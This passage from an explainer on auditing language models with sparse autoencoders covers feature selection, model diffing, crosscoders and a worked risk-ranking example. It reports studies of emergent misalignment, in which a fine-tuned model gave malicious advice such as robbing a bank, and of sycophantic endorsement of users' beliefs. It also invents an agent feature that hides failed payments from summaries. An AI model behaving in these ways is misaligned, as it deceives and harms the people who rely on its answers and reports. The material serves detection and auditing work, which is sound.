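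A latent that has nothing to do with the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. Enkhbayar used the smallest t that satisfied

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. With 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for Pythia-70M, 129 of 512 latents passed, or 25.2%.

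The 75% of latents that the method didn't select may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and if two latents carry the same information, the classifier may give nearly all the weight to one of them. The study also tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, which left out the rare ones. The guarantee on false discoveries depends on approximating the latents' values with a bell curve, which fits poorly when latents are usually zero. And because the labels describe the reviews rather than the model's answers, a latent can pass even if the model doesn't use it.

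With enough text, a real difference can also pass a statistical test even if it is too small to matter. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) therefore sets a minimum size for the difference as well as controlling false discoveries. A language model then screened the candidates and kept 0.2–4.0% of them. To check a latent's description, the system writes 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. One latent was first described as responding to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French.

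### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model starts to misbehave after further training, researchers can narrow down which features might be responsible by looking for those that changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, it told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

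The researchers ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after this training. Out of 2.1 million SAE latents, they picked the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding one of these ten directions made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the retrained model behave better. The strongest latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the usual tests found no misbehaviour.

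Wang and colleagues note that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could produce it reliably. The training was also so short and narrow that the cause of the misbehaviour was likely to be among the largest changes. After longer and more varied training, many latents will change for unrelated reasons.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) improved on this by using attribution. They had one model answer the same prompt several times, paired a bad answer with a good one, and calculated how much more each latent had contributed to the bad answer. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activity. The method also needs only one model. They studied two behaviours, giving malicious answers and wrongly endorsing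 users' beliefs, and the same latent, for provocative language, ranked first for both.

Comparing two models can also make old features look new. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, in which each latent has a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction in the older model has shrunk to zero, the feature seems to have appeared during the later training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the latents that looked new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B might not be new. The sparsity penalty can remove a weak direction even though the older model has the feature, or other latents may already represent the feature in that model.

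One check takes a latent's direction in the newer model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. If the best multiple is 0.9 for the older model and 1 for the newer one, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature is hardly new. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is new. Far fewer shared features looked new in crosscoders that keep only the most active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty.

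In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some of their crosscoder's latents for each model. In tests on artificial data, this crosscoder found more of the features that only one model had, but also more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms deliberately, arguing that in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable if somebody checks the alarms afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a model may not use a feature even if it really is new.

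### Finding concepts nobody suspected

Peng and colleagues, like Nanda, think SAEs are most useful when a researcher has neither an earlier model nor a hypothesis, because they supply a long list of specific concepts that nobody had to name in advance.

In one example, researchers used an SAE to study the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. They converted pairs of responses into latents and looked for latents that predicted which response people preferred. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasized environmental sustainability. Someone listing likely preferences in advance could easily have missed both.

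Once the researchers have put a concept such as toxicity into words, they can label the responses for it directly, without the latent, and count how often the toxic ones get the higher rating. If the latent was unreliable or its description was wrong, the count will show it. This check establishes only that the pattern is in the ratings, which is enough for cleaning up the ratings but not for finding out what a chatbot trained on them has learned.

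### An order of tests

These methods suit different stages of an investigation. For the hiring model, an auditor could work through the stages in this order:

1. State the question. "Does an applicant's sex change the score?" names an output to measure, which "Is the model fair?" does not. Researchers disagree about how early to settle on a question, so the auditor might first spend some time looking around without one.
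2. Find candidates. Attribution works if the auditor can measure the score, a comparison works if there is an earlier version of the model, and an SAE can suggest possibilities if there is no hypothesis. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because later tests can remove them.
3. Test use. The auditor ablates or steers each candidate, does the same with comparable latents, and measures the score at the end of the letter. A candidate that has no effect may still have a backup elsewhere in the model, so this alone doesn't clear it.
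4. Repeat on different data. Picking the strongest of many candidates tends to exaggerate its effect, so the auditor should measure the effect again on letters that played no part in the selection, including letters for other kinds of job.
5. Judge the consequence. A change of 0.2 in the score is harmless if it moves nobody across the threshold for an interview, and serious if it moves 300 women below it. People have to decide what counts as serious.
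6. Sample from what was set aside. The auditor draws some of the rejected latents at random and examines them as carefully as the candidates.

The auditor runs the quickest tests first and saves careful human judgement for the short list that remains. A random sample of the rejected latents then shows roughly how many relevant ones the earlier steps missed. If all 300 latents in the sample turn out to be irrelevant, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected latents are relevant, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if the auditor rejected 40,000 latents, there could still be almost 400 relevant ones among them. It makes sense to draw extra samples from the latents that the first filter was most likely to miss, such as those that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are.

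### A common feature and a rare one

An invented example shows why rare features deserve this extra attention. A company has an AI agent that pays invoices and writes a short summary of each one. One feature is active on 10% of invoices and only turns the summary's sentences into bullet points. Another is active on one invoice in 100,000, after certain kinds of failed payment, and makes the agent leave the failure out of the summary.

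Ablating the formatting feature raises the model's prediction loss by 0.02 on the invoices where it is active, and ablating the other feature raises it by 3. An unwanted bullet point wastes a penny's worth of someone's time, while an unreported failure costs the company £50,000 in penalties and lost supplies.

| Measure, averaged over all invoices | Formatting feature | Error-reporting feature | Ranked first |
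|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is active | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Formatting |
| Effect on prediction loss | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.00001 × 3 = 0.00003 | Formatting |
| Expected harm | 0.1 × £0.01 = £0.001 | 0.00001 × £50,000 = £0.50 | Error reporting |

The formatting feature is 10,000 times as common as the error-reporting feature and has about 67 times the effect on average loss. But over a million invoices, the expected harm from the error-reporting feature is £500,000, 500 times the £1,000 from the formatting feature.

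Measuring the loss only where each feature is active would also rank the error-reporting feature first, by 3 to 0.02. This helps find candidates, but it would rank a feature for an unusual surname just as highly. Only the estimate of harm separates the error-reporting feature from the surname feature, and that estimate comes from the company, not the model. A rough estimate is enough here because the formatting feature would rank first only if an unreported failure cost less than £100. But the formatting feature might be the relevant one for a blind employee whose screen reader handles bullet points badly.

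The rare feature is also easy to miss. A random sample of 10,000 invoices has only about a 10% chance of including one that activates it, and the auditor would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A filter that keeps the most active latents, like the one in the knockoff study, would have discarded it before any test. An auditor who began by asking whether the agent reports failed payments could instead write a few hundred test invoices in which payments fail in as many different ways as possible.
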